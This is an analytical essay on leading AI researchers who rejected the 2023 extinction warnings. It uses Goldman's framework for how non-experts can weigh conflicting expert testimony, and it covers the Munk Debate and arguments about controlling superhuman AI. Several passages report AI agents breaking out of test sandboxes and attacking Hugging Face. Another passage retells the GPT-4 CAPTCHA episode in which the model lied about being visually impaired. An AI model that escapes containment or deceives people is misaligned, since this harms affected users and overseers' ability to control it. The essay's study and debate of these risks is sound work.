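# Eminent AI researchers who rejected the 2023 extinction warnings, and how to weigh their testimony

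## The 2023 warnings and the researchers who rejected them

In the spring of 2023, hundreds of computer scientists, company heads and public figures signed warnings that artificial intelligence (AI) could be catastrophic for all of humanity. The most prominent computer scientists among them were Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three researchers who shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. The third winner, Yann LeCun, publicly called the idea ridiculous, and other senior researchers also rejected the warnings, some for very different reasons. Readers without technical training therefore have to decide how much the dissent of well-qualified people should lower their confidence in a warning from people who are about as well qualified.

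The dispute revived in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a post that accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". The post drew over 110 million views. Axios, in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), wrote that the public had just discovered how routinely AI researchers put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10 or 20 percent, and sometimes far higher. Fortune (2026) compared Coxon's post with a nearly identical one from May 2024, which drew 6.1 million views, and judged that the audience had changed more obviously than the argument.

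### The letter and the statement

The first warning was an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that works on threats to human existence. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March and in the news from 29 March, called on all laboratories to stop training any system more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. GPT-4 was the newest large language model from the company OpenAI. Large language models are programs trained on enormous amounts of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. With further training on human feedback, they can hold a conversation, write computer code or summarise a contract. OpenAI's ChatGPT, which had introduced most people to the technology a few months earlier, runs on such models.

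The signatories wanted a public, verifiable pause, and a government moratorium if the laboratories did not agree. Developers would spend the six months writing shared safety rules, which outside experts would audit. The letter expressly exempted AI development in general from the pause. It warned of propaganda, job losses, nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and the loss of control over civilisation, but did not use the word "extinction".

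More than 1,100 people had signed the letter when Fortune (2023) reported on it, including Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak, and the count later reached 31,810. The Decoder named AI researchers who had signed, including Bengio, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, three people from Google's sister company DeepMind, and Gary Marcus. Marcus, already known as a critic of language models, signed despite his low opinion of the current systems. Hinton, who still worked for Google at the time, did not sign.

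Hinton left Google soon afterwards. The New York Times broke the news on 1 May (SiliconANGLE, *Deep learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaves Google, warns of AI risks*, 2023). In a post the same day, Hinton wrote that he had left so that he could speak about the dangers of AI without having to consider the effect on Google, and that the company had "acted very responsibly" (Neowin, *Geoffrey Hinton, the "Godfather of AI", has departed Google*, 2023).

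The second warning, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, followed on 30 May. It says in a single 22-word sentence that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that day, Goudarzi (2023) put the number of signatories at more than 350.

According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the organisers verified each signature by email or personal contact. Hinton and Bengio head the list. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed, as did Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard textbook on artificial intelligence. Leaders from Meta, LeCun's employer, did not sign.

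According to the press release, the signatories also included three Turing Award winners, but the published list has five, three of whom won for AI. The third winner counted in the press release was Martin Hellman, who won for cryptography and whom the organisers list under "Other Notable Figures" rather than "AI Scientists". The other two on the list are Joseph Sifakis, a 2007 laureate who won for methods of checking hardware and software for errors, and Andrew Barto, who won later for his work on reinforcement learning (training a system by trial, error and reward).

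### What "extinction" meant, and what the sentence left open

Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, chose the word "extinction" deliberately. *The Reason Extinction Risk Has Become AI's Biggest Meme* (Low, 2023) reprints an article by Will Douglas Heaven of MIT Technology Review in which Hendrycks explains that "existential risk" can mean many things to many people. That phrase usually also covers futures in which humans survive but permanently lose any say over what happens to them. The narrower term, extinction risk, means the chance that AI leads to the death of all humans. Surveys of experts often combine extinction and permanent, severe disempowerment in one question, so the answers don't estimate the risk of extinction alone.

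The statement gives no probability, date or explanation of how extinction would happen, so its signatories could agree on it while fearing different things. Hendrycks said that many of them worried about other risks too. Heaven turned to the philosopher Karina Vold, who also signed, for the reasoning behind such fears. Her argument has three premises: humans may build a machine that outsmarts every other intelligence, they may be unable to control it, and it may do things they do not want, including wiping them out. The premises and the conclusion are only claims about what is possible, and Vold concedes that arguments about an unprecedented event have to be theoretical. A person can accept all three premises and still think the risk is tiny, which is one reason "for" and "against" are crude labels in this dispute.

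She also conflates capability and agency in her outline. Capability is what a system can do when somebody sets it a task. Agency is a system's pursuit of goals through steps it chooses itself, including steps nobody asked for. A chess program is extraordinarily capable at chess but has no agency outside the game, so it does nothing further when the game ends. Hinton's example from May 2023, in which robots reroute the power grid to give themselves more power, requires both properties, because the robots must be able to manipulate the grid and must set about doing so without being instructed to.

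### The people who said no

Hinton and Bengio are called "the converts" here because they came to treat extinction from AI as a serious risk only in 2023. "The dissenters" are the prominent researchers who publicly rejected the warnings, whatever their reasons.

At a press event in Paris in June, LeCun called the notion of a grave AI threat to humanity "preposterously ridiculous" (Taylor, 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*). Joelle Pineau, his colleague at Meta, found the whole conversation "unhinged" (Heikkilä, 2023, *How existential risk became the biggest meme in AI*). Andrew Ng told Heaven that he still struggled to see how AI could lead to human extinction. Kyunghyun Cho, in an interview with VentureBeat about the statement, warned against glorifying "hero scientists". Melanie Mitchell and LeCun argued against Bengio in a public debate in Toronto that June.

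Emily Bender mocked the statement on the day it appeared. She, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell had already answered the pause letter in March. They had a particular reason to respond, because the letter's first reference is their 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, which Mitchell had signed with the pseudonym "Shmitchell". The letter cites the paper as evidence of AI's "profound risks to society and humanity".

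| Researcher | Field | Standing | Employer in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | Deep learning, especially image recognition | 2018 Turing Award, with Hinton and Bengio | Meta (chief AI scientist); New York University |
| Andrew Ng | Machine learning | Cofounder of Google's AI lab in 2011; former chief scientist at Baidu | Landing AI (chief executive) |
| Melanie Mitchell | Complex systems; abstraction and analogy in AI | Author of a widely read introduction to AI (2019) | Santa Fe Institute |
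| Kyunghyun Cho | Deep learning, especially machine translation | Programme co-chair of three leading conferences: ICLR 2020, NeurIPS 2022, ICML 2022 | New York University; Genentech |
| Joelle Pineau | Reinforcement learning | Leader of a drive for reproducible results in machine learning | Meta (vice president of AI research); McGill University |
| Timnit Gebru | AI ethics; bias in data and face recognition | Former co-leader of Google's Ethical AI team | Distributed AI Research Institute (founder) |
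| Emily Bender | Computational linguistics | First author of the 2021 paper on language models | University of Washington |
| Margaret Mitchell | Language technology; AI ethics | Former co-leader of Google's Ethical AI team | Hugging Face (chief ethics scientist) |

LeCun, Ng, Cho and Pineau made their names by building learning systems, much as the converts did. Cho is especially close to them. ICLR's *Kyunghyun Cho* records that he was a postdoctoral fellow under Bengio in Montreal until 2015 and later spent three years at Facebook AI Research, part of what is now Meta. Gebru, Bender and Margaret Mitchell belong to AI ethics, which studies the harm that systems already in use do to people, such as discrimination. AI safety, the field behind the extinction statement, is mostly about what more powerful systems might do. Outsiders easily confuse the two fields. Häggström (2024), in *On the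 troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, recalls that the quantum computing expert Scott Aaronson admitted he had thought the terms more or less synonymous until 2022, when he learned that the two communities "despise each other". Melanie Mitchell doesn't fit well with either the system builders or the AI ethics researchers.

### Choosing between experts without being one

A reader weighing this disagreement faces what Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, called the novice/2-experts problem, in which two apparent authorities contradict each other and the listener either has no opinion on the subject or does not trust her own. Goldman asked whether such a listener, while remaining a novice, can have good grounds for believing one side more than the other, and he listed five possible sources of evidence.

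A novice can first consider the experts' arguments. Many of their claims are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that the novice cannot tell whether they are true, but she can still watch how the experts respond to each other. If one answers every point and the other keeps leaving rebuttals unanswered, that is some sign that the first knows more, though Goldman warns that people can mistake polish for knowledge.

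Next she can ask how many other experts agree with each side. Goldman's treatment of this is the most exact part of the paper, and it rests on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a piece of testimony is if a claim is true than if it is false. Let H be the claim, X the fact that a first expert believes it, and Y the fact that a second expert does too. Then

$$\frac{P(X, Y \mid H)}{P(X, Y \mid \text{not-}H)} = \frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \text{not-}H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \text{not-}H)}$$

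The last fraction is what the second expert adds. Suppose the first expert is three times as likely to believe H if it is true as if it is false. A second, equally reliable expert who reached the same view independently raises the ratio from 3 to 9. But if the second expert follows the first expert 80 percent of the time whether H is true or false, the last fraction is 0.8 divided by 0.8, which is 1, and the ratio stays at 3. It would stay at 3 even with a thousand such followers. So a small group of independent and reliable experts can outweigh a larger group who take their opinions from one another.

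Credentials are Goldman's third source. He treats a degree or professional post as an indirect form of agreement, because established experts award it to people who have mastered what those experts consider fundamental. The 2018 Turing Award shows that this test is of little use for comparing the most eminent researchers. *AI Researchers Win Turing Award* (ACM SIGAI, 2019) records that Bengio, Hinton and LeCun shared the prize for breakthroughs that made deep neural networks a critical part of computing. (These networks are layers of simple calculating units that learn from examples, and every large language model is one.) Because researchers on both sides hold the prize for the same work, it cannot favour either side. Credentials may still distinguish other pairs of researchers, though which credentials bear on extinction at all is a further question.

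The fourth consideration is the experts' interests and biases. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38 percent of the studies sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. Such a gap can arise without anyone lying. He thought bias was harder to deal with when it runs through a whole discipline, because a novice who checks an expert's claims with colleagues is then consulting people who share the bias.

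He thinks the last source, track records, may be the best. A novice cannot predict an eclipse, but she can see whether it happens on the predicted day, and if the same astronomer keeps being right, she has reason to credit him with knowledge she lacks. This test is hard to apply to extinction. If the warning is right, confirmation will come too late to be useful, and a year in which humanity survives does little to refute a warning that gave no date. A novice can instead check the nearer-term predictions both sides have made, especially about what AI systems would be able to do and how soon.

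Goldman called his own conclusion "decidedly mixed", and Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, is more pessimistic. Levy accepts that the five tests identify the right things to look for, but denies that a layperson can apply them in the hard cases without the expertise she lacks. A well-prepared debater will outshine a true expert who debates badly. Judging whether scientists in a field defer to one another too much also requires knowing how much deference is healthy there, which varies by field.

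The objection is strong against anyone who hopes to determine which expert is right. It has less force against the more modest aim, which Goldman also allowed for, of giving one expert somewhat more credence than another. The reader here has to decide how far to adjust a probability, and evidence too weak to settle a dispute can still justify some adjustment. Levy's doubts apply most strongly to judging arguments and counting how many experts hold each view. Experts' employers and dated predictions are at least on the public record, although it takes some inside knowledge to say how much a salary influences an expert's judgement.

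The following sections apply these tests in turn. They begin with what each dissenter denied, because two experts who seem to disagree may be answering different questions.

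## Sorting what each dissenter denied

News reports of the Paris press event on 13 June 2023 agreed that Yann LeCun had said "preposterously ridiculous", but differed on what he was describing. Taylor reported that it was the idea that AI poses a grave threat to humanity. NDTV's *Meta Scientist Yann LeCun Dismisses AI Threat To Humanity*, which relays the BBC's report, says he dismissed experts' fears of such a threat. An ABC News text, reprinted in the AI Now Institute's *Dispute over threat of extinction posed by artificial intelligence* (2023), credits the remark to MIT Technology Review and applies it to the fear of an AI takeover. Digital Trends' *AI pioneer says fears of existential threat are overblown* gives the narrowest version, in which LeCun ridicules only the idea that a superintelligent AI would escape human control.

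Much the same happened in May 2026 with the words "extremely destructive". Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026) applied them to fears of extinction. A day later, Angelo's *An AI 'godfather' says CEOs hyping job loss are 'extremely destructive'* (2026) applied them to company heads who exaggerate job losses.

A headline can survive this kind of blurring. It does more damage when a reader wants to use the dissenters' statements as counter-testimony, meaning as evidence about the risk itself. At least five different denials appeared in the press under the heading of scepticism:

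1. Extinction by AI is impossible, or so improbable that nobody needs to plan for it.
2. It could happen one day, but that day is too distant to matter now.
3. It will not come from the present kind of system.
4. It deserves less attention than the harm AI already does.
5. The people who warn of it have bad motives.

Only a dissenter who calls extinction impossible, or its probability negligible, has directly said how likely it is. Someone who calls it distant may think the chance is nearly zero this decade but substantial this century. Someone who doesn't expect current systems to cause it has made a claim about language models, which is reassuring only as long as developers build nothing else.

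The claim about priorities contradicts the statement of 30 May, which was about what should be a global priority, but it's compatible with almost any probability of extinction. A person could put that probability at 5 percent and still want regulators to deal with discriminatory software first. The accusation of bad motives concerns the people issuing the warnings. If a company head would issue the same warning whether or not the danger were real, the warning has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the reader should ignore it. Ignoring it returns her to the estimate she held before she heard it and gives her no reason to go lower.

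### LeCun: superhuman machines that obey

LeCun thinks machines will surpass humans, although people often assume he thinks they will never match us. He told the reporters in Paris that there was "no question" machines would surpass us, as Taylor recorded, though he expected it to take many years. He rejected the warnings about what would follow, arguing that the machine would sit in a data centre with an off switch, and that its makers wouldn't build it if they found it was unsafe.

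LeCun gave a fuller explanation nine days later, when Rudyard Griffiths interviewed all four speakers just before a public debate in Toronto. He called AI safety "just another engineering problem" and said nobody would switch on a superintelligence by accident. Engineers would begin with systems much less intelligent than people, keep them in a sandbox (a sealed computing environment), and gradually make them smarter. He argued that the machines would have no wish to dominate anyone, because that wish comes from our evolution as a hierarchical social species, and orangutans lack it. He also said that people abandon dangerous technologies, as they did with the nuclear-powered cars and rockets that engineers seriously considered in the 1950s.

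Griffiths also asked LeCun which of his opponents' arguments he found most credible. The answer shows that his confidence depends on scaling falling short and on an untested design working. LeCun said that large language models like ChatGPT are "intrinsically unsafe", and that if scaling them up produced human-level intelligence, the result would be unsafe too. He didn't believe that scaling would get there, and Kahn (2023), in *Meta's chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers 'preposterous'*, reported his view that such models were a passing fad. He had a safer design in mind to replace them, but conceded that nobody had built it, so nobody knew whether it worked. He said, in effect, that he wasn't worried because he had a solution.

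So his denial that extinction is a realistic prospect depends on his denial about present systems, on an untested design (or some other one) succeeding, and on every developer being willing to stop if safety proves unattainable. The first is close to his own field, so a reader can give his judgement on it more weight than his judgement on whether competing companies and states would stop.

His tone has hardly changed since. He told TIME, in *Yann LeCun*, that there was "certainly no existential risk with current AI systems", a narrower claim than the one he made in Paris. When the Wall Street Journal asked him in 2024 whether AI would become smart enough to threaten humanity, he replied, according to TechSpot, that this was "complete B.S." In posts from October 2023 that DailyAI reproduced, he had also questioned the motives of the heads of rival laboratories, accusing them of attempting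 regulatory capture, in which established firms shape rules to protect themselves from competitors. He accused Hinton and Bengio only of giving those firms ammunition.

The most recent statements come from October 2026, after LeCun had left Meta and founded AMI Labs in Paris. *'I think he's completely deluded'* (Constantin, 2026) summarises LeCun's 1 October interview with Fortune. LeCun does not worry "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. He also professed "zero concerns" about a run of incidents in which AI agents had broken out of their test environments, including the July attack on the software platform Hugging Face by agents from OpenAI. He called the incidents totally preventable, saying that the agents had done what people asked, the sandboxes were badly designed, and many laboratories lacked a basic grasp of cybersecurity.

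That explanation may well be right, but it doesn't fit well with what he told Griffiths in 2023, when the sandbox was one of his reasons for calm. If leading laboratories can't build a sound sandbox, his argument that competent engineers will keep advanced AI under control holds only if those engineers are different from the ones at these laboratories, or at least much better. He has also shifted a little on motives. He now calls Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "deluded", and blames "paranoia" among followers of effective altruism, a movement that puts much of its effort into reducing AI risk. Calling Amodei deluded implies that he believes what he says, whereas the charge of regulatory capture works best against people who don't believe their own warnings.

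On 12 October LeCun told a press conference in Seoul that AI taking over the world was science fiction, according to 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. He said that present AI is not smart enough to control humanity and that its progress is too gradual for a superhuman system to appear suddenly. He also said that current systems reproduce knowledge people have already accumulated, except in mathematics and software development, and that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers. This last claim is hard to reconcile with his 2023 statement to Griffiths that the language models then in use, not only their scaled-up successors, were intrinsically unsafe.

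### Ng: no route in sight

Andrew Ng's denial was more tentative. A week after the statement of 30 May, he wrote in his newsletter (*Existential Risk? I Don't Get It!*, 2023) that he struggled to see how AI could pose "any meaningful risk" of extinction. He accepted that AI carried risks of bias, inaccurate output, job losses and concentrated power, but expected the benefits to far outweigh them.

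He then recommended four other commentators, and the letter blurs their different claims together. Chris Manning, a Stanford specialist in language technology, said that a quiet majority of AI researchers thought the risks manageable. Emily Bender called talk of doom a distraction from real harms. Matteo Wong, writing in The Atlantic, called it a decoy. The investor Marc Andreessen compared it with earlier moral panics, and Ng added examples from an online archive of people fearing that elevators caused brain fever and that recorded sound would harm babies. Manning's claim is about how much danger there is and how many experts agree. Bender ranks problems, Wong suspects a diversion, and Andreessen offers a historical pattern. A reader could accept Bender's ranking and reject the other three claims.

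The pattern is also weaker than it looks, because an archive of foolish fears leaves out the fears that proved justified. It therefore can't show how often people were right to be afraid of a new technology. Ng himself noticed that, unlike earlier waves, the 2023 wave had been joined by prominent scientists.

Ng said only that he knew of no route to extinction. This is some evidence against an obvious route, since someone with his knowledge of machine learning would probably notice one. It is weaker evidence if the route runs through biology, warfare or politics, where he has no special advantage. He ended by saying that he felt an ethical duty to keep an open mind, and that he would talk to people who saw the danger and report back. By the autumn, according to DailyAI's account of an interview with the Australian Financial Review, he was saying that large technology companies were playing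 up fears of AI. That moves him at least partly from the first denial on the list to the last.

### Melanie Mitchell: nothing in the foreseeable future

Melanie Mitchell limited her rejection to the present and the near future, a qualification that press summaries tended to drop. She told Griffiths that she couldn't possibly say what AI would be like in 500 years. She said that current systems were tools that people used, with no agency or desires, and she didn't expect AI to become capable or autonomous enough "in any near future" to take over every part of human life.

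Mitchell's evidence included a widely reported story from that spring, in which GPT-4 hired a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA (the puzzle websites use to keep out bots) and lied to him about being visually impaired. She looked into it and found that a person had been involved at every step. GPT-4 had no access to the web. A human typed everything in, and suggested using a hired worker when the model's first reply didn't work. This makes the story poor evidence of agency in 2023, but it doesn't rule out agency in later systems. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face three years later had no person guiding each step, even if LeCun is right that they were only carrying out their task.

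Mitchell's second argument doesn't depend on the state of the technology. Complex societies are fragile in some ways, but they also have layers of institutions and technical safeguards that absorb shocks, and any attempt to destroy humanity would have to get through all of them. This is a reason to consider extinction much less likely than ordinary catastrophe. How much less likely depends on whether the layers fail independently, and she gave no estimate.

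### Cho, Pineau and the ethics researchers: the wrong conversation

Several dissenters were mainly criticizing the public conversation. Kyunghyun Cho, in his June 2023 VentureBeat interview, complained that stories of doom were drawing attention away from the benefits and harms of AI already in use. Joelle Pineau was also describing a conversation when she used the word "unhinged" in Heikkilä's newsletter. The word alone doesn't show whether she thought the subject was imaginary or thought people were discussing a real subject badly. Both researchers clearly thought the warnings were overdone, but we can't infer from either remark how likely they thought extinction was.

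Bender and Timnit Gebru were more explicit about what should concern people instead of extinction. Bender's list, as Ng quotes it, includes discrimination, surveillance, data theft and the exploitation of workers. In their March 2023 reply to the pause letter, Bender, Gebru and Margaret Mitchell argued that the people and companies deploying AI now are responsible for its harms, and that regulators should focus on them.

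Bender has a further objection that does bear on probability. The 2021 paper she wrote with Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and others compares a language model to a parrot, because it strings words together according to how they combine in its training text, without understanding what they mean. If that is true and remains true as the models grow, then nobody has begun to build a mind that could escape control, and talk of superintelligence is a category mistake. Quoting only her objection about present harms, as Ng did, makes her sound more agnostic about extinction than she is.

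### Marcus: serious risks, no imminent extinction

Gary Marcus, a critic of language models who signed the pause letter anyway, fits neither of the two camps. In a post of 10 September 2026, he again accepted that AI poses serious risks but rejected the claim that it would cause human extinction in the near term.

This makes Marcus a partial dissenter. His post contradicts Jacob Coxon's viral resignation message, which, in Constantin's summary, said that staff at the laboratories believed AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. It does not contradict the 2023 statement, which gave no date. Someone who sorts researchers only into supporters and dissenters could therefore put him in whichever group they prefer.

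### Positions in 2023 and in late 2026

| Researcher | What they denied in 2023 | Position by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | That superhuman AI would escape control; that language models would lead to it; from October, also the good faith of rival laboratories | Unchanged, and repeated in May and October 2026; now at AMI Labs |
| Andrew Ng | That there is any visible route to extinction; from the autumn, also the motives of large companies | No known reversal |
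| Melanie Mitchell | That AI is an existential threat in the foreseeable future | No known reversal |
| Kyunghyun Cho | That extinction deserves the attention it was getting | No known reversal |
| Joelle Pineau | That the conversation was a sane one; no explicit claim about probability | No known reversal; left Meta in May 2025 |
| Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell | That hypothetical future harms should come before present ones | No known reversal |
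| Emily Bender | The same, and that language models understand anything | No known reversal; repeated her case against AI hype in a 2025 book |
| Gary Marcus (partial dissenter) | That current systems are anywhere near human intelligence; he nevertheless signed the pause letter | Accepts serious risks, rejects near-term extinction |

None of them is known to have since accepted the warnings. The most visible changes are in their jobs. Pineau left Meta in May 2025 (University Affairs, *Former Facebook VP champions Canadian digital sovereignty*), and LeCun now has his own company. *The AI Con*, which Bender wrote with the sociologist Alex Hanna, shows no softening of her position.

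This steadiness is weak evidence of either conviction or stubbornness. LeCun has made new statements that can be compared with his old ones. Cho's and Pineau's best-known remarks on extinction are a few sentences from one month in 2023, so silence from them could mean that they hold the same view or that they have lost interest in the question. It also matters whether a dissenter's reasons needed updating. Someone who rejected the warnings because the chatbots of 2023 couldn't act on their own needs a new reason once companies sell agents that can, while someone who rejected them because society is resilient does not.

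### The same verdict from incompatible premises

LeCun and Bender both reject the extinction warnings, but for reasons that can't both be right. LeCun is spending his career working toward machines that are smarter than people. He expects AI research to produce them and believes engineers can keep them obedient. Bender sees no intelligence of the relevant kind in language models and regards the prospect of superintelligence as hype that companies use to sell products. They do agree that scaling up language models won't produce a human-level mind.

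LeCun's premises clash with Melanie Mitchell's as well. He argues that intelligence doesn't bring any particular desires with it, so a superhuman machine can be perfectly docile. The essay *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates* describes an earlier podcast in which Mitchell argued that a truly intelligent machine would understand what people really meant by an incomplete instruction, or else wouldn't deserve to be called intelligent. LeCun's safety comes from building the right drives into the machine. On Mitchell's argument some of it comes from the intelligence itself. (Understanding what people want is of course different from caring about it, a gap that her argument has to close.)

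How much should this bother a reader who is inclined to believe the dissenters? In one respect it helps them. Experts who reach a conclusion by different routes are unlikely to have copied it from each other, and Goldman's formula gives independent opinions more weight. But it also means that she can't pile up their arguments. A small calculation shows the trap. Let *q* be the probability that superhuman machines arrive, and *c* the probability that people keep control of them if they do. The probability of losing control is then

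$$q \times (1 - c)$$

Two imaginary dissenters, with invented numbers, could both put the risk at about 0.5 percent for different reasons. The first thinks superhuman machines almost impossible but has no faith in anyone's ability to control them, so *q* is 0.01 and *c* is 0.5. The second is nearly certain that they will arrive and even more certain that they will be controlled, so *q* is 0.99 and *c* is 0.995. A reader who respects both equally and averages their premises gets a *q* of 0.5 and a *c* of about 0.75, which makes the risk nearly 13 percent, far higher than either dissenter's estimate.

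Averaging the experts' conclusions would have kept her at 0.5 percent. Whether that is the right procedure depends on what she thinks the experts are good at. If she trusts their overall judgement, their agreement on the conclusion matters most. But she may trust each of them on only one part of the argument, such as LeCun on what machines will be able to do, and then she has to find the other part elsewhere. Someone who believes LeCun that superhuman machines are coming, but isn't persuaded by his account of how to control them, has more reason to worry than before.

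### The Munk Debate

The best-known debate between the two sides took place at Roy Thomson Hall in Toronto on 22 June 2023. Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* gives the resolution as "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Bengio and Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and president of the institute behind the pause letter, argued for it. LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued against it.

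Griffiths, who also moderated, interviewed the speakers about the cases they brought on stage. Tegmark described three ways AI could wipe people out. A system might relentlessly pursue a goal that doesn't match ours and destroy us as a by-product, much as people have driven species extinct by clearing rainforest for money. A human might deliberately use AI to kill as many people as possible. Or companies, armies and governments that leave decisions to AI might outcompete those that don't, until humans are neither in control nor needed.

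Bengio put most weight on misuse. He thought that once AI systems smarter than people were easy to obtain, somebody would almost certainly give them instructions that led to catastrophe, out of malice or misunderstanding. LeCun replied that bad actors have existed as long as tools have, and that good people outnumber them, have more funding and would have more powerful AI. As an example, he said social media platforms already use AI to remove terrorist propaganda. Mitchell found only the misuse scenario plausible, but she rejected it too because she doubted that AI gave anyone a uniquely powerful new way to destroy humanity.

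LeCun's example is less comforting than he meant it to be. A defence that stops 99 percent of attempts to release an engineered plague may have failed completely, even though the same rate would be a good result for a platform removing violent posts. Whether the better-equipped side wins depends on how much harder defence is than attack, so having more well-meaning people doesn't guarantee a successful defence against every weapon.

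The speakers barely engaged with each other's arguments about machines that pursue goals of their own. Bengio argued that almost any goal gives a system a reason to preserve itself and control its surroundings, since it can't finish the task otherwise. This thesis is known as instrumental convergence. LeCun answered that machines wouldn't inherit the primate urge to dominate, and Mitchell answered that they had no desires at all. Neither reply fully answers Bengio's argument, which requires only that a system have a goal and the ability to plan. But Mitchell was right that in 2023 the other side had to predict such a system because it couldn't point to an existing one.

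In several of these exchanges, people interpreted the question differently. For example, they differed over whether to count the precautions that people will take. LeCun saw no existential threat because engineers would solve the problem, while Bengio wanted people to acknowledge the threat so that somebody would solve it. LeCun's comparison with turbojets can support either side. Jet engines are extremely safe today because engineers spent decades treating their failure as a deadly danger.

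The resolution mentioned neither a date nor a type of system, but the speakers also kept returning to how soon human-level AI would arrive and whether language models would lead to it. Bengio told Griffiths that he would be worried even if it were 20 years away. Mitchell's denial covered the foreseeable future, but she didn't say how long that is. The two statements might be fully compatible. If Mitchell meant 15 years and the danger Bengio fears begins in 20, they disagree about whether to start preparing, but not about what will happen in the next 15 years.

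The speakers also mixed the question of how large the risk was with the question of what to do about it. Tegmark wanted a pause. Mitchell warned that talk of extinction could distract from misinformation and bias, and deprive humanity of some of AI's benefits. But a person may think extinction quite possible and oppose a pause as useless, or think it very unlikely and support one for other reasons. The two sides also disagreed, without quite saying so, about who had the burden of proof. Tegmark and Bengio asked the audience to accept that nobody could rule the danger out, while their opponents wanted evidence that it was real. Tim Scarfe and David Foster, who discussed the evening in MLST's *Munk Debate on AI commentary*, found the arguments largely speculative and especially faulted Tegmark for giving no credible mechanism. That complaint is fair against anyone claiming that extinction is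 likely, but it has less force against the claim that extinction is possible, which the word "threat" also allows.

Before the debate, 67 percent of the audience supported the resolution and 33 percent opposed it, and 92 percent said they were open to changing their minds. At the end, the voting system failed. The moderator asked for a show of hands, a result of 61 to 39 appeared on the screen without explanation, and the organisers asked people to vote by email instead. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) gives the official result as a three-point swing and a win for LeCun and Mitchell, which implies a final vote of about 64 to 36. A blog post from the following week, *The Munk Debate on AI R&D*, puts the swing at four points.

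By the rules of the series, then, the side that moved the audience won, although nearly two thirds of the voters still disagreed with it. Even the movement may have had nothing to do with who argued better. Suppose that both teams were equally persuasive and each converted the same fraction *f* of the other's supporters. The side that started with 67 percent has more people to lose, so the net swing against it is

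$$67f - 33f = 34f \text{ points}$$

With *f* at about 9 percent, that comes to three points, so an exact tie in persuasiveness would have produced the official result. In this example, about 9 percent of the audience changed their opinions, and most of the changes cancelled out. Munk Debates (2023) said, when promoting a report on the evening, that only 3 percent changed their opinions, but a net swing of three points doesn't show that.

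An accurate count would have been no more informative about extinction. The people in the hall had chosen to buy tickets, and most were presumably novices in Goldman's sense, listening to the same four experts as anyone who watches the recording. Their votes depended on how fluently the speakers talked and on what the voters already believed. A three-point swing would have been about as likely whether AI is going to kill everyone or never could.

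## Judging the charge that Hinton and Bengio left their field

Hinton and Bengio owe their reputations to their work on neural networks. Judging whether AI could kill every human also requires knowing how well people can secure computers and laboratories, what an engineered pathogen can do, how governments behave under pressure, and how well anyone can forecast an unprecedented event. A career spent training networks teaches none of this. On this view, the two men are intelligent laymen on most of the question, and their Turing Award, which they won for work on neural networks, is no reason to defer to them.

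### Who made the charge

It is hard to find a leading dissenter who says that Hinton and Bengio left their field when they warned of extinction. The closest example is a 2023 forum post, written after its author saw Hinton's words persuade an unconvinced friend that May. *The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers* questions whether the intuitions of people who succeeded at building neural networks carry over to predicting what a superintelligence would do, and it applies that question to LeCun as well as to the pioneers who had become worried.

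The author credits all three with backing neural networks when most of the field preferred symbolic AI (programs built from explicit rules and logic), but reduces that credit because they were drawn to the networks' resemblance to the brain, which is probably not why the networks work. The post concludes that the three deserve more weight than most other sources. But any single expert deserves less weight on this question than on most others, because it has "no real experts", so the friend had changed his mind too much.

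LeCun has said something similar about jobs. In April 2026, after Dario Amodei predicted heavy losses of entry-level work, LeCun wrote that Amodei knew nothing about how technological revolutions affect labour. According to Capacity, he told people not to listen to "Sam, Yoshua, Geoff, or me on this topic" either. On 20 April, LeCun (2026) added that he loved Hinton but that Hinton understood "even less than Dario" about the subject. He listed five people to consult instead, including the economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor.

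That rule is consistent, since he applied it to himself, but he broke it two weeks later when he told Axios that the idea of AI erasing 20 percent of jobs was "ridiculously stupid". He may have been repeating what economists had told him. That excuse doesn't cover extinction, because he relies on his own authority when he calls that fear mistaken.

Other critics of the converts made complaints that did not dispute anyone's competence. Margaret Mitchell, quoted in Fortune (2023) in May, said that Hinton had the privilege of skipping over discrimination, hate speech and nonconsensual pornography to worry about something further off. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) objected that other AI risks were more urgent and that the industry leaders who signed the statement wanted rules that would cement their own power.

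Kyunghyun Cho's objection to "hero scientists" differs from the charge that Hinton and Bengio left their field, though the two are easy to confuse. In a June 2023 interview with VentureBeat, he professed immense respect for Hinton, Bengio and LeCun, all of whom he had worked with. He said that individuals can have their own views of which futures are likely and how bad each would be, and that these views always contain something subjective, unlike results in the hard sciences. He had once regarded hero stories as harmless fun, but he now objected to how much prominence the media and the letters gave two individuals. Progress in AI came from thousands of people over decades, not from one scientist working alone in a laboratory, and Cho thought the letters always put Hinton and Bengio at the top for a reason.

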